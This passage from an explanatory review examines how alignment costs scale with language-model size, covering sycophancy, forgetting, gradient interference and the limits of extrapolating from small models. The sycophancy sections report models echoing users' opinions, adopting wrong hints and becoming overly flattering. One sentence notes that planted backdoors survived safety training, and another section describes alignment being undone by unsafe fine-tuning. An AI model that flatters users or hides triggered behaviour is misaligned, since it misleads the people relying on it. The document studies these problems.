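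Canale checked the failure rate at regular points in training, and a model passed if its rate was below the target at two checks in a row. Its MMLU score also had to stay within 2 points of its starting value, so that it couldn't pass by losing capability. The intervals in the table are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for several analyses at once.

| Failure | Rate before training, smallest to largest model | Target | Exponent for compute | Exponent for examples |
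|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 53% to 12% | 10% | −0.05 (−0.58 to 0.33) | −1.05 |
| Risky stated dispositions | no trend (37% to 48%) | 5% | 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) | −0.52 |
| Sycophancy | 61% to 96% | 55% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.27) | −0.11 |

According to these fits, a model ten times larger needs about 9% as many examples to correct false answers and 30% as many to correct risky dispositions. For sycophancy, it needs about 78% as many, but the interval is too wide to tell whether a larger model needs more or fewer examples.

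Much of the larger models' apparent advantage on false answers came from starting closer to the target. The target was 10%, and the 72B model started at 12%, while the smallest started at 53%. When Canale instead set each model's target at half its starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00. The exponent for dispositions, where all sizes started at similar rates, hardly changed under the same check.

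The smallest model also has a large influence on the exponents. It met the targets for false answers and dispositions in only one of six runs, because correcting it reduced its capability too much. Without the 0.5B and 1.5B models, the exponent for dispositions rises from 0.48 to 0.71, so the advantage of size may be smaller among large models.

A single run can strongly affect the sycophancy result. The only planned run at 72B needed more than 2,000 examples, which suggested that the training needed rises sharply at the largest size. Canale then added two more runs, and both met the target within 256 examples, about the same as the 14B and 32B models. Including these runs lowers the exponent to 0.83, which still doesn't settle whether larger models take more training to align.

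Training against one failure sometimes reduced another. Training on true answers lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. In this case, adding up the effort needed to fix each failure separately would therefore overstate the total. In a separate test, safety training often failed to remove planted backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger) when the trainer didn't know the trigger.

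### Do the exponents hold up?

Canale repeated the tests for false answers and dispositions on five Qwen3 base models from 0.6B to 14B parameters. The exponents were −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for dispositions, and both intervals stayed below 0.9, the limit set in advance for counting the relative cost as falling. Without the smallest model, the result for false answers still held, but the exponent for dispositions rose to 0.85 and its 95% interval, 0.52 to 1.20, extended above the limit. Canale did not repeat the sycophancy test because only three of the five models were competent enough at the task.

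Both model families come from Alibaba, and the single-author study has not been peer reviewed. It uses one training method per failure, with low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, equal to 0.3% of the model's size at 72B. Full RLHF might scale differently.

The tests are also narrow. Every question has two options, and the score depends on the probabilities the model gives to the letters A and B. A model could learn to pick the right letter without improving its answers in conversation. The sycophancy test has 2,000 items, but they come from only 55 different questions.

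The exponents measure only training compute, although finding failures and checking corrections also cost money. In the Qwen2.5 runs, evaluation alone took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models with 3B or more parameters.

### Sycophancy: more common or harder to remove?

A failure can be more common in larger models without being harder to correct. In Canale's study, larger models matched the user's opinion far more often than smaller ones before corrective training, but they did not clearly need more examples to correct this.

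The idea that larger models are more sycophantic goes back to Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested models of up to 52B parameters in 2022. According to *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), Perez's team found more sycophancy in larger models, and RLHF did not reduce it and sometimes made it worse.

Wei and colleagues found the same size trend in Google's PaLM models. They asked questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, and counted how often a model chose the option that matched the user's stated view. This rate rose by 19.8% from 8B to 62B parameters and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. Training the 8B model to follow instructions raised the rate by 26.0%, more than going from 8B to 62B did.

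One explanation they offer is that larger models are better at working out which option matches the user's opinion. On this view, a small model may seem independent only because it fails to work this out, so the sycophancy tests would partly measure reading comprehension.

They also tried to train models not to repeat a user's opinion. Each training example paired a claim that was clearly true or false with a user who agreed or disagreed at random, so the user's opinion did not help predict the answer. This training made models of every size between 4.7% and 10.0% less likely to repeat a user's opinion.

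A second test used absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the extra training, models of all sizes tended to agree with a user who endorsed one. Afterwards, the larger models rejected them almost every time, but the 8B model always accepted them. Wei and colleagues suggest that it was too small to tell true claims from false ones, so the examples could not teach it to separate truth from opinion. In this study, sycophancy was more common in large models but easier to correct.

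The correction took more compute at 540B than at 8B. Every model trained for 1,000 steps, which took about 21 chip-hours at 8B and about 3,070 at 540B. The larger model has 68 times as many parameters but used 144 times as many chip-hours. Some of that difference probably reflects how efficiently the hardware ran. The researchers did not look for the fewest steps each model needed.

### Does sycophancy still rise with size?

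In more recent tests whose questions have a correct answer, larger models are often less sycophantic. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that larger models kept to correct answers more reliably when a user gave a wrong opinion. But when they gave in, they tended to be more confident in the wrong answer than smaller models were.

These results may be consistent with the earlier ones. When a model has learned the answer to a question, it can rely on that answer instead of the user's view, but on a political question it has only the user's view to rely on. The rise in Canale's untrained models likewise came mostly from political questions.

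Resistance to sycophancy depends heavily on training as well as size. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that resistance increased roughly with the logarithm of size in Qwen models from 2B to 14B. However, its measure of resistance was 13.1 for Qwen3-4B and 6.4 for Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model of the same size. *SyPS* (2026) found that the largest model it tested, Llama 3.3 70B, was the least sensitive to social cues, but that sensitivity varied widely among models between 7B and 14B.

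Greater ability can also make a model more sycophantic when agreeing takes skill. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 adopted a wrong hint on 8 of 100 hard mathematics problems, while the much older GPT-3.5 never did. The paper's explanation is that GPT-3.5 could not construct an argument leading to the suggested answer. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 adopted wrong hints 24% to 32% of the time.

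Results conflict for models that also process images. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found that sycophancy fell steeply with size among small open models that scored pictures of fantasy characters. *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) found that most models became more sycophantic overall as they grew, including when they had recognised the trap in the question.

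More alignment training does not always help, because preference data can cause sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to prefer responses that match their beliefs, and notes that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that sycophancy increased with the number of preference pairs used in DPO. Removing over 70% of the dataset did not change the behaviour, so filtering out a few bad examples would probably not help.

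### How easily further training undoes alignment

Larger models may also lose their alignment faster. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen models with 0.5B, 4B and 7B parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The larger models' safety scores fell faster at first and levelled off sooner. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones.

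They call this rebound and explain it as a return to behaviour learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a compressed version of all its training data. When the model is trained on new data, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining text.

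This argument is about dataset size, so the claim about model size rests mainly on the three Qwen models. Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative law to future work.

Their other main experiment shows no clear trend with size. They saved versions of a model during training, then compared training a later version on an earlier one's answers with doing the reverse. Training the later version on the earlier one's answers always produced a lower training loss, which they take as evidence that models resist alignment. But the difference was larger for Llama 2 13B than for Llama 2 7B in only four of nine comparisons. The lower loss could also mean that the earlier version's answers were easier to predict.

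Faster learning could explain the rebound even if large models have no special tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour. If a large model learns more from each example, a hundred unsafe answers will change it more than they would a small model, just as fewer safe answers were enough to correct it in Canale's study. Canale's review of earlier work also cites an experiment on models from 1.5B to 72B parameters, in which the larger models were more susceptible to harmful training data. To separate the two explanations, researchers could continue training on harmless text unrelated to safety and see whether larger models still lose their alignment sooner.

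A correction that takes little training therefore won't necessarily last. Canale stopped each run once the model had met its target at two checks in a row, and did not test whether the correction would hold up under further training.

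## Why would a larger model suffer less conflict between objectives?

Larger models likely have less conflict between objectives partly because they forget less of what they know when they learn something new. They also have more dimensions in which to keep two objectives apart, so training on one may disturb the other less. Experiments show that forgetting and interference can both cause an alignment tax. There is weaker evidence that they explain why the tax shrinks with size, and neither would be enough to turn a tax into the bonus that Anthropic observed in its two largest models.

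### Do larger models forget less?

If forgetting causes the alignment tax, models should mostly lose skills that alignment training doesn't exercise, and these losses should approach zero as models grow. Mixing some of the original training text into alignment training should also prevent them.

*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found that larger image models forgot less when they learned a new task. Each model first trained on about 14 million labelled images, then learned to tell apart five kinds of object, such as birds and cats, and then another five. While learning the second five, a model with 5.7M parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first five, and a model with 86.7M lost less than half a percent.

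Larger models forgot less only if they had been pretrained. Without pretraining, they forgot roughly as much as small ones. The pretrained models also started out better at the first task, so the researchers stopped their training on it early to match the accuracy of the models without pretraining. The pretrained models still forgot less. A preliminary test on language models, using film reviews and Wikipedia, showed a similar pattern.

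Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran a much larger experiment on language models at Apple. They trained models of five sizes, from 41M to 1.27B parameters, and then trained each one further on text from one of twelve domains, such as scientific papers. They measured forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on its original kind of text, and fitted this formula to 1,500 runs:

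$$\text{rise in loss} = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of new tokens, and $p$ is the share of original text mixed into the new training data. The other letters are constants for each domain, and $E$ is small. For scientific papers, $\alpha$ is 0.74 and $\beta$ is 0.30, so making the model ten times larger divides the main term by about 5.5, while training on ten times as many new tokens doubles it.

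According to the same formula, mixing in 1% of original text reduces this kind of forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger. OpenAI used a similar remedy, mixing pretraining text into RLHF. This removed most of its 175B model's alignment tax when prompts contained solved examples, so forgetting probably caused much of that tax.

The effect of size in the Apple experiment may be overstated, because the models also differed in how they were trained. The largest model had seen about 20 times as much text as the smallest before the new training began, and Ramasesh and colleagues found that longer initial training by itself reduces forgetting. The two largest models were also trained with a learning rate less than a third of the others', so each step changed their parameters less.

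### A study that found the opposite

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, reported that forgetting worsened as model size increased. They trained BLOOMZ models, which could already follow instructions, on five narrow tasks in a row, starting with text simplification and ending with headline writing. They measured forgetting as the percentage drop from a model's initial score, averaged over the five stages.

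The last column below is an added calculation. It assumes that guessing scores 25% on the reading test, which has four options per question.

| BLOOMZ size | MMLU, before and after all five tasks | Forgetting on MMLU, as Luo and colleagues measured it | Reading comprehension, before and after | Share of above-chance reading score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2%, 23.8% | 9.5% | 36.8%, 27.3% | 81% |
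| 1.7B | 28.7%, 24.5% | 10.7% | 42.7%, 30.1% | 71% |
| 3B | 30.0%, 24.3% | 14.6% | 48.3%, 31.4% | 73% |
| 7.1B | 33.1%, 25.6% | 18.4% | 48.8%, 33.1% | 66% |

On MMLU, which also has four options, every model ended up scoring close to chance. The 7.1B model fell furthest because it started highest, as Luo and colleagues also suggest. The 1.1B model started only about two points above chance. On reading comprehension, where the models started further above chance, the largest model kept a bigger share of its above-chance score than the smallest did. So the data don't clearly show that larger models forget more.

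The training also caused an unusual amount of forgetting because the models learned one narrow task at a time, with no other data to maintain their general skills. LLaMA-7B's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to 26.8%, but only to 30% when the researchers added 10,000 general instruction examples to the training. Alignment training should cause less forgetting because it usually covers a wide range of requests and often uses a KL penalty to limit how much the model can change.

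### Forgetting in released models

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 real models with the versions they came from. They looked at individual questions, because an average can hide forgetting. If a model loses the answers to 8% of the questions and gains the answers to another 8%, its score doesn't change. The alignment tax measures only the net result:

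$$\text{tax} = \text{share newly wrong} - \text{share newly right}$$

They also subtracted the changes expected from lucky guesses. After instruction tuning, forgetting was low to moderate, was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, and decreased as models grew. Many mathematics answers became correct, but the paper is inconsistent about whether these gains rise or fall with size, so it doesn't show how the tax changes.

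Size was also no longer a reliable guide to forgetting when assistants went through extensive further training in reasoning. Models trained on a broad mixture showed little to moderate forgetting, while models trained mainly on code forgot a lot. Some of that loss was a formatting problem. For example, when the answer options were numbers, a code-trained model might give the number instead of the required letter. Harmon and colleagues did not control the training, so they can't say how much each difference between the models mattered.

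### When training on one objective harms another

Forgetting describes what a model loses. Interference between gradients is one way the loss can happen. The gradient of an objective, as used here, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves that objective fastest. If two objectives have gradients of length 1, a small step of length $s$ along the first changes the second by

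$$s\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. In the table, the first gradient is (1, 0) and the step has length 0.1, so the first objective always improves by 0.1.

| Angle | Second gradient | Change in the second objective |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | +0.05 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.05 |

When the directions that improve two objectives are 90 degrees apart, training on one doesn't affect the other, but at 120 degrees each point gained on the first lowers the second by half a point.

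More dimensions could help because two random directions in a large space are usually close to perpendicular. In $d$ dimensions, the square of their cosine averages $1/d$, so the cosine is typically about 0.1 in size in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. Ramasesh and colleagues similarly found that the internal representations of different classes overlapped less as their image models grew.

Random directions are as likely to be slightly less than 90 degrees apart as slightly more, so extra dimensions reduce accidental help as well as accidental harm. This mechanism predicts that the tax shrinks to zero. A bonus would require an angle below 90 degrees between the objectives' gradients, or some other cause, such as easier access to existing abilities. Real gradients also aren't random. Being helpful and solving a mathematics problem both depend on understanding the request, and they will still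 do so in a wider model.

### Removing the interference

If interference causes part of the tax, removing the overlapping part of each safety update should reduce it. In the 120-degree example, this means subtracting from the first gradient its component along the second:

$$(1,\,0) + 0.5\,(-0.5,\,0.87) \approx (0.75,\,0.43)$$

A small step in this new direction leaves the second objective unchanged and keeps 75% of the gain on the first.

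Sun and colleagues did this during safety training. They estimated a capability gradient for helpfulness and another for truthfulness, each from about 200 examples, and removed the part of every safety update that lay in the plane of these two directions. The table shows the tax on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, when they trained Qwen2.5 assistants to imitate safe answers.

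| Model | IFEval before safety training | Tax, ordinary training | Tax, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 22.6% | 5.4 points | −1.3 points |
| 3B | 54.7% | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 7B | 64.3% | 7.0 points | 1.3 points |

Most of the tax on this test disappeared at every size. Scores on StrongReject, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, were only one to three points lower than with ordinary training, so the method didn't just weaken the safety training. The method used extra general data to find the two directions, but mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data the usual way made the 7B model much less safe and preserved less of its IFEval score.

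Sun and colleagues found that the effect of model size on the IFEval tax depended on the training method, with the same models and test. Under ordinary training, the 7B model lost the most points. Under DPO, the tax fell from 6.5 points at 0.5B to 2.2 at 3B and 1.1 at 7B. The results therefore don't show that interference shrinks with size.

The directions that matter also change during training. In a 7B model trained with DPO without the method, the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 3.3% to 1.6%. With the method, the score was 3.4% when the researchers updated the capability directions every five steps. When they estimated the directions only once, it fell to 1.5%, so the method no longer gave any protection.

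### A geometric account of the tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, formalizes the idea of overlapping directions in a mathematical theory that includes a prediction about model size. A model's internal representation is the list of $d$ numbers that one of its layers holds while processing text, where $d$ is the model's width. The theory assumes that safety corresponds to one direction, $v$, in the space of these representations, and each capability to another. Alignment training shifts the representation by a limited distance $B$, which stands for the KL budget.

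Young defines the tax rate as

$$\tau = \lVert P_C\, v \rVert^2$$

where $P_C v$ is the part of the safety direction that lies in the space spanned by the capability directions. With a single capability, $\tau$ is $\cos^2\theta$. The most safety a developer can gain without changing any capability is then $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. At 120 degrees, $\tau$ is 0.25, and 87% of the maximum safety gain is free.

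To predict the effect of width, Young assumes that a model packs its features into the available dimensions more or less at random. The tax rate then has two main parts:

$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m}{d}$$

The first part, $\tau_0$, comes from capabilities that are inherently related to safety. One of Young's examples is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation. The second part comes from $m$ unrelated capabilities that overlap with safety only because they share a limited number of dimensions. This part shrinks as the model gets wider, unless $m$ grows just as fast.

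Suppose $\tau_0$ is 0.1 and there are 100 unrelated capabilities. Increasing the width from 1,000 to 4,000 lowers the tax rate from 0.2 to 0.125, but the share of safety achievable without losing capability rises only from 89% to 94%. Width also grows much more slowly than the parameter count. Across the Apple models, parameters increased 31-fold and width only fourfold.

The theory also covers conflicts between two aims of alignment. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness are at right angles, but helpfulness has an overlap of 0.5 with some capability and harmlessness an overlap of −0.5. If training holds that capability fixed, what remains of the two aims has an overlap of

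$$\frac{0 - (0.5)(-0.5)}{\sqrt{(1-0.25)(1-0.25)}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

which means that improving one now helps the other. Protecting a capability can therefore ease a conflict between two other objectives, at least on paper.

The tax rate has a serious weakness because squaring removes the sign of the overlap. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees both give a tax rate of 0.25, although a step towards safety raises capability in the first case and lowers it in the second. At an angle of zero, the paper's equation gives equal gains in safety and capability, yet Young describes this as the hardest case, where any gain in safety reduces capability. The real conflict is at 180 degrees. The tax rate measures how closely safety and capability are connected, so it can't predict whether a model will have a tax or a bonus.

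Young ran no experiments. The paper lists earlier findings that fit the theory, but Young doesn't count them as evidence, since many other theories would fit them too. Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across a family of models. A tax that keeps falling with width would come from crowding, and one that levels off would be inherent. The theory holds only for small changes, and the shifting directions in Sun and colleagues' experiment suggest this limit matters in practice.

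### Do capability and truthfulness stop competing?

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) claims that an alignment tax becomes a bonus above a certain model size. The paper compares scores on HellaSwag, which it treats as a test of reasoning, with scores on TruthfulQA across 63 models from 16 families. The two scores had a correlation of −0.989 among eight Pythia models from 70M to 12B parameters, but a positive correlation among large models from several families. Amin estimates that the change occurs at about 3.5B parameters for Pythia and between 0.12B and 7B for other families.

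This resembles Anthropic's result, but Amin's 63 models are all base models, so the correlations can't measure the alignment tax. In the one before-and-after comparison, RLHF raised an internal measure of agreement between reasoning and truthfulness from 0.871 to 0.952 in a 4B Gemma model. Because that comparison covers only one model, it can't show whether the effect changes with size.

A strong correlation across sizes also doesn't show that two abilities compete, because any two scores that change steadily with size will be strongly correlated. Larger base models may do worse on TruthfulQA because they are better at imitating human text, including popular misconceptions. This would also explain why scores on the other tests in the study generally rose together while only TruthfulQA scores fell.

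The model size at which the change occurs is also uncertain. Amin's 95% interval for Pythia runs from 2.9B to 13.4B, which extends beyond the largest model in the family. A correlation of −0.989 across all eight sizes makes a clear reversal within that range unlikely. Amin presents OLMo, another family of open models, as independent confirmation, but used OLMo's own scores to calibrate the boundary.

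### Dividing by width

Amin argues that the conflict comes from models being too narrow. In the paper, dividing both scores by model width changes Pythia's correlation from −0.989 to +0.963, and four other families change in the same way. But dividing two scores by the same growing number can produce this result even when they have no real relationship, as these invented scores show.

| Relative width | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | HellaSwag ÷ width | TruthfulQA ÷ width |
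|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The original scores have a correlation of −1, but after the division, both columns fall and the correlation is +0.99. Amin acknowledges this problem and points to a separate experiment on Pythia-1B. There, the model's final layer reduced the similarity between its representations of reasoning and truthfulness prompts from 0.725 to 0.639, and replacing that layer with a wider one raised the similarity to 0.805.

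That is a real intervention, but similar representations don't necessarily make answers more truthful. The final layer also increased the similarity in the 410M model, which is in the range where the scores supposedly conflict, so a narrow final layer can't explain the conflict in small models generally.

The evidence about training data is suggestive at best. The internal similarity was 0.025 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.830 in the newer Qwen3-1.7B. Amin attributes the increase mainly to better-selected data but acknowledges that other parts of the training also changed.

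Amin also added a "truth direction" to the representations of Pythia models as they generated text. The abstract says that this corrected 60% of misaligned outputs in small models, but the results section reports only that it changed the output on 60% of prompts in the 410M-parameter model. One prompt for the model to continue said that all birds can fly and that penguins are birds. The changed answer called the Antarctic a paradise for penguins, which is closer to the subject but hardly corrects the false premise that all birds can fly.

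### Which explanations have interventions tested?

The best-supported explanation is that larger models forget less. Researchers have changed how much models forget by adding old training text and by removing pretraining. The experiment without pretraining also tested the effect of size directly and found that larger models lost their advantage, but it used image models.

Sun and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that interference causes part of the tax at a given size. To show that interference also explains an advantage of larger models, researchers would need to find a training recipe under which the tax clearly shrinks with size, then remove the overlap at every size and see whether the difference between sizes disappears. In the DPO runs, which come closest to this test, the IFEval tax with the overlap removed was 0.2 points at 0.5B, 1.8 at 3B and 0.9 at 7B, so the small model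 lost its disadvantage. This is a promising hint, but it needs repeating because it rests on only three sizes and differences of a point or two among the larger models.

The evidence for the other explanations is mainly that they fit the trend. No one has tested Young's prediction about width, and Amin's interventions did not measure the alignment tax. Anthropic's reward-model results fit the idea that larger models are better at recognising harmful requests before judging a response, but no experiment has changed this ability while holding model size fixed.

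## How far can results from small models be extrapolated?

Results from small models can be a fair guide to models a few times larger with the same design and training. For much larger models, they become unreliable, and sometimes even the direction of an effect changes.

Bai and colleagues found that RLHF helped their 13B and 52B models on zero-shot tests, and added a footnote warning about small models. If they had stopped at 2.7B, they would have seen only a tax on average. Many teams can't afford to test models much larger than that. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, for example, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested ordering safety data from easy to hard on 8B and 9B models, and left larger models to future work because of the computing cost.

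### When a tax turns into a bonus

Researchers often extrapolate a cost with a power law, $C = aN^{\alpha}$. Taking logarithms turns it into a straight line,

$$\ln C = \ln a + \alpha \ln N$$

which they fit to the sizes they have and then extend. This fails for a tax that becomes a bonus, because a negative cost has no logarithm. The fitted cost can shrink towards zero but never pass it.

Suppose a 100M model pays a tax of 6 points and a 1B model pays 4. These invented figures fit two different trends perfectly:

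| Invented tax in points | 100M | 1B | 10B | 100B | 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law: a third less with each tenfold increase in size | 6 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Straight line: 2 points less with each tenfold increase | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Excluding models that gain capability from safety training would make it possible to take the logarithm of every tax, but it would also remove the evidence against the power law. Canale proposes converting the change in capability into an equivalent amount of training compute and fitting that amount, which can be positive or negative. If a safety-trained model scores like one pretrained with 10% less compute, its tax is 10% of its pretraining compute.

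Even a better formula doesn't guarantee a regular trend, because the test scores behind a tax often change irregularly as models improve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend. The setup mattered too. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used a different model design, question format and number of answer options. The models were untuned, so these results don't measure a tax, but a tax calculated from such scores may be just as irregular unless the irregularities cancel out.

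### Costs that grow at different rates

A fit on small models can also get the direction right and badly underestimate the growth. Suppose a model needs two corrections, with a combined cost of

$$C(N) = N^{0.5} + 0.01\,N^{1.5}$$

where $N$ is model size in arbitrary units. The local exponent is the slope of $\ln C$ against $\ln N$ at a given size, or roughly the percentage by which the cost rises when the model grows by 1%:

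$$\frac{d \ln C}{d \ln N} = \frac{N}{C}\,\frac{dC}{dN} = \frac{0.5\,N^{0.5} + 1.5 \cdot 0.01\,N^{1.5}}{N^{0.5} + 0.01\,N^{1.5}} = 0.5\,w_1 + 1.5\,w_2$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two corrections' shares of the total cost, so the local exponent is an average of 0.5 and 1.5 weighted by those shares.

| Model size $N$ | First correction | Second correction | Total cost | Share from second | Local exponent |
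|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 99% | 1.49 |

The second correction adds almost nothing to the cost at the smallest size but makes up nearly all of it at the largest. A researcher who measured the cost only at sizes 1 and 100 would get an exponent of about 0.65 and predict a cost of 396 at size 10,000, which is about 1/25 of the true cost.

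Canale proves that the same thing happens with any number of corrections. If each cost is positive and follows its own power law with exponent $\alpha_r$, and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the local exponent of the total, then

$$\frac{d\bar{\alpha}}{d \ln N} = \sum_r w_r\,(\alpha_r - \bar{\alpha})^2$$

The right side is a variance, which can't be negative, so the local exponent never falls as models grow. Unless all the exponents are equal, a power law fitted to small models will underestimate the alignment tax for every larger one. In one of Canale's invented cases, a fit on the visible sizes gives an exponent of 0.91, while the fastest-growing correction has an exponent of 1.15. Someone with only the fit would think the alignment tax was growing at about the same rate as the budget, but it will eventually outgrow the budget.

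Canale's measurements suggest that the trend steepens in larger models. The compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew with an exponent of 0.48 across all sizes of Qwen2.5, but a curved fit gave a local exponent of 0.99 at 72B, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33.

The proof assumes that the costs add up. If correcting one failure also reduces another, as Canale sometimes found, the total cost grows less than the formula predicts. If a failure gradually disappears as models get larger, a fit to small models could overestimate the cost.

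### Models too weak to show a trade-off

A model that scores barely above guessing will have an alignment tax close to zero whatever the training does, because it has almost no ability to lose. Researchers who include such a model in a size sweep may wrongly conclude that the tax appears only in larger models.

A model can also be too small to show the behaviour being studied. Canale notes that a 70M base model can't be meaningfully sycophantic, and recommends leaving out any model that can't do the underlying task. In the reanalysis of attacks on Pythia classifiers, the smallest model failed this check on two of the four tasks because its accuracy was below 90% before any attack. *aiXamine* suggests that a model needs a minimum size to learn complex safety behaviour.

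If behaviour changes abruptly at some threshold of model size, a formula fitted only to models below that threshold cannot predict where it lies. Pan and colleagues saw such abrupt shifts in their simulations, and would not have found them by testing only smaller networks.

### Small models that nobody tuned properly

Small models can also do badly because their training settings don't suit them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, pretrained models of 4M to 268M parameters with many randomly chosen settings. At 4M, only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134M. A researcher who tried four random settings would have about a 28% chance of finding a good one at 4M and a 73% chance at 134M. With only four settings per size, they could not see the scaling law in their data, and they needed 256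 to estimate it accurately.

These experiments covered the pretraining of models far smaller than most assistants. If alignment training behaves similarly, a team that tries only a few settings will tend to find a larger tax in small models than it would with well-chosen settings. That would add to the doubts about how Anthropic's 2022 sweep trained its small models.

### How many sizes are enough?

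Even when a power law is the right formula, a few sizes don't determine its exponent very precisely. Canale's protocol, published in October 2026, gives the uncertainty for $m$ model sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. The half-width of a 95% interval, the number after the ± sign, is

$$\frac{t_{m-2}\,\sigma}{\sqrt{S}}, \qquad S = (R \ln 10)^2\,\frac{m(m+1)}{12(m-1)}$$

where $R$ is the number of tenfold steps between the smallest and largest model. The residual spread, $\sigma$, measures how far the logarithm of the cost typically lies from the fitted line. The multiplier $t_{m-2}$ comes from Student's t distribution and is larger when there are fewer points from which to estimate the spread. With five sizes over a hundredfold range, $S$ is about 13.3 and $t_3$ is 3.18, so the half-width is $3.18\sigma/3.64$, or $0.87\sigma$.

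The first row below is an added calculation with the same formula, and the others are Canale's.

| Number of sizes | Range of sizes | Half-width | Largest spread that gives ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100-fold | 3.9σ | 0.03 |
| 5 | 100-fold | 0.87σ | 0.11 |
| 7 | 100-fold | 0.63σ | 0.16 |
| 8 | about 160-fold | 0.52σ | 0.19 |

Researchers would need to know the alignment tax at each of five model sizes to within about 11% to estimate the exponent to within 0.1. The spread in Canale's Pythia analysis was 0.59, so the tax typically differed from the fitted line by a factor of 1.8. With that spread and one run at each of five sizes, the exponent would be uncertain by ±0.51. For a model a hundred times larger than those in the middle of the data, this alone makes the predicted tax uncertain by a factor of about ten in either direction.

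Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, used a different method and found that a similar minimum number of models was needed. They estimated more than a thousand scaling laws from 485 pretrained models and concluded that five models are "a safe bet" for predicting the loss of a larger one. Five is probably too few for predicting an alignment tax of a few points, because loss is a much smoother measure.

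Choshen and colleagues also recommend training more sizes rather than repeating the same size with different random seeds. Researchers who work with released models can't easily do this because the developer has already chosen the sizes. They can repeat the alignment training, which helps show whether a result is noise. In one case, an apparent sharp rise in the alignment tax of correcting sycophancy disappeared after two extra runs at 72B. But repeating the alignment training can't average out a peculiarity of the pretrained model. Choshen and colleagues point to Pythia 2.8B, which can make predictions worse when researchers add it to a fit.

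### Parameter counts as a measure of capability

Extrapolating by size assumes that models with more parameters are more capable, but this assumption is becoming less reliable across models of different ages and designs. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, was Google's PaLM, with 540B parameters. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed that score with 3.8B, a 142-fold reduction, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of its annual AI Index.

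*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) found a similar pace. It estimates how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's performance, then divides that by the model's actual parameter count. Among open base models released since 2023, the highest ratio doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a 142-fold reduction in model size for the same performance takes about two years. The figure depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference model, and some newer models may have trained on material similar to the benchmarks.

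One reason is longer pretraining. In the usual formula for pretraining loss,

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where $D$ is the amount of text and the other letters are constants, a smaller model can match a larger one by training on more text. Mixture-of-experts models complicate the count itself, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Canale points out that the total and active counts can differ tenfold or more, so the same model might count as 200B or 20B.

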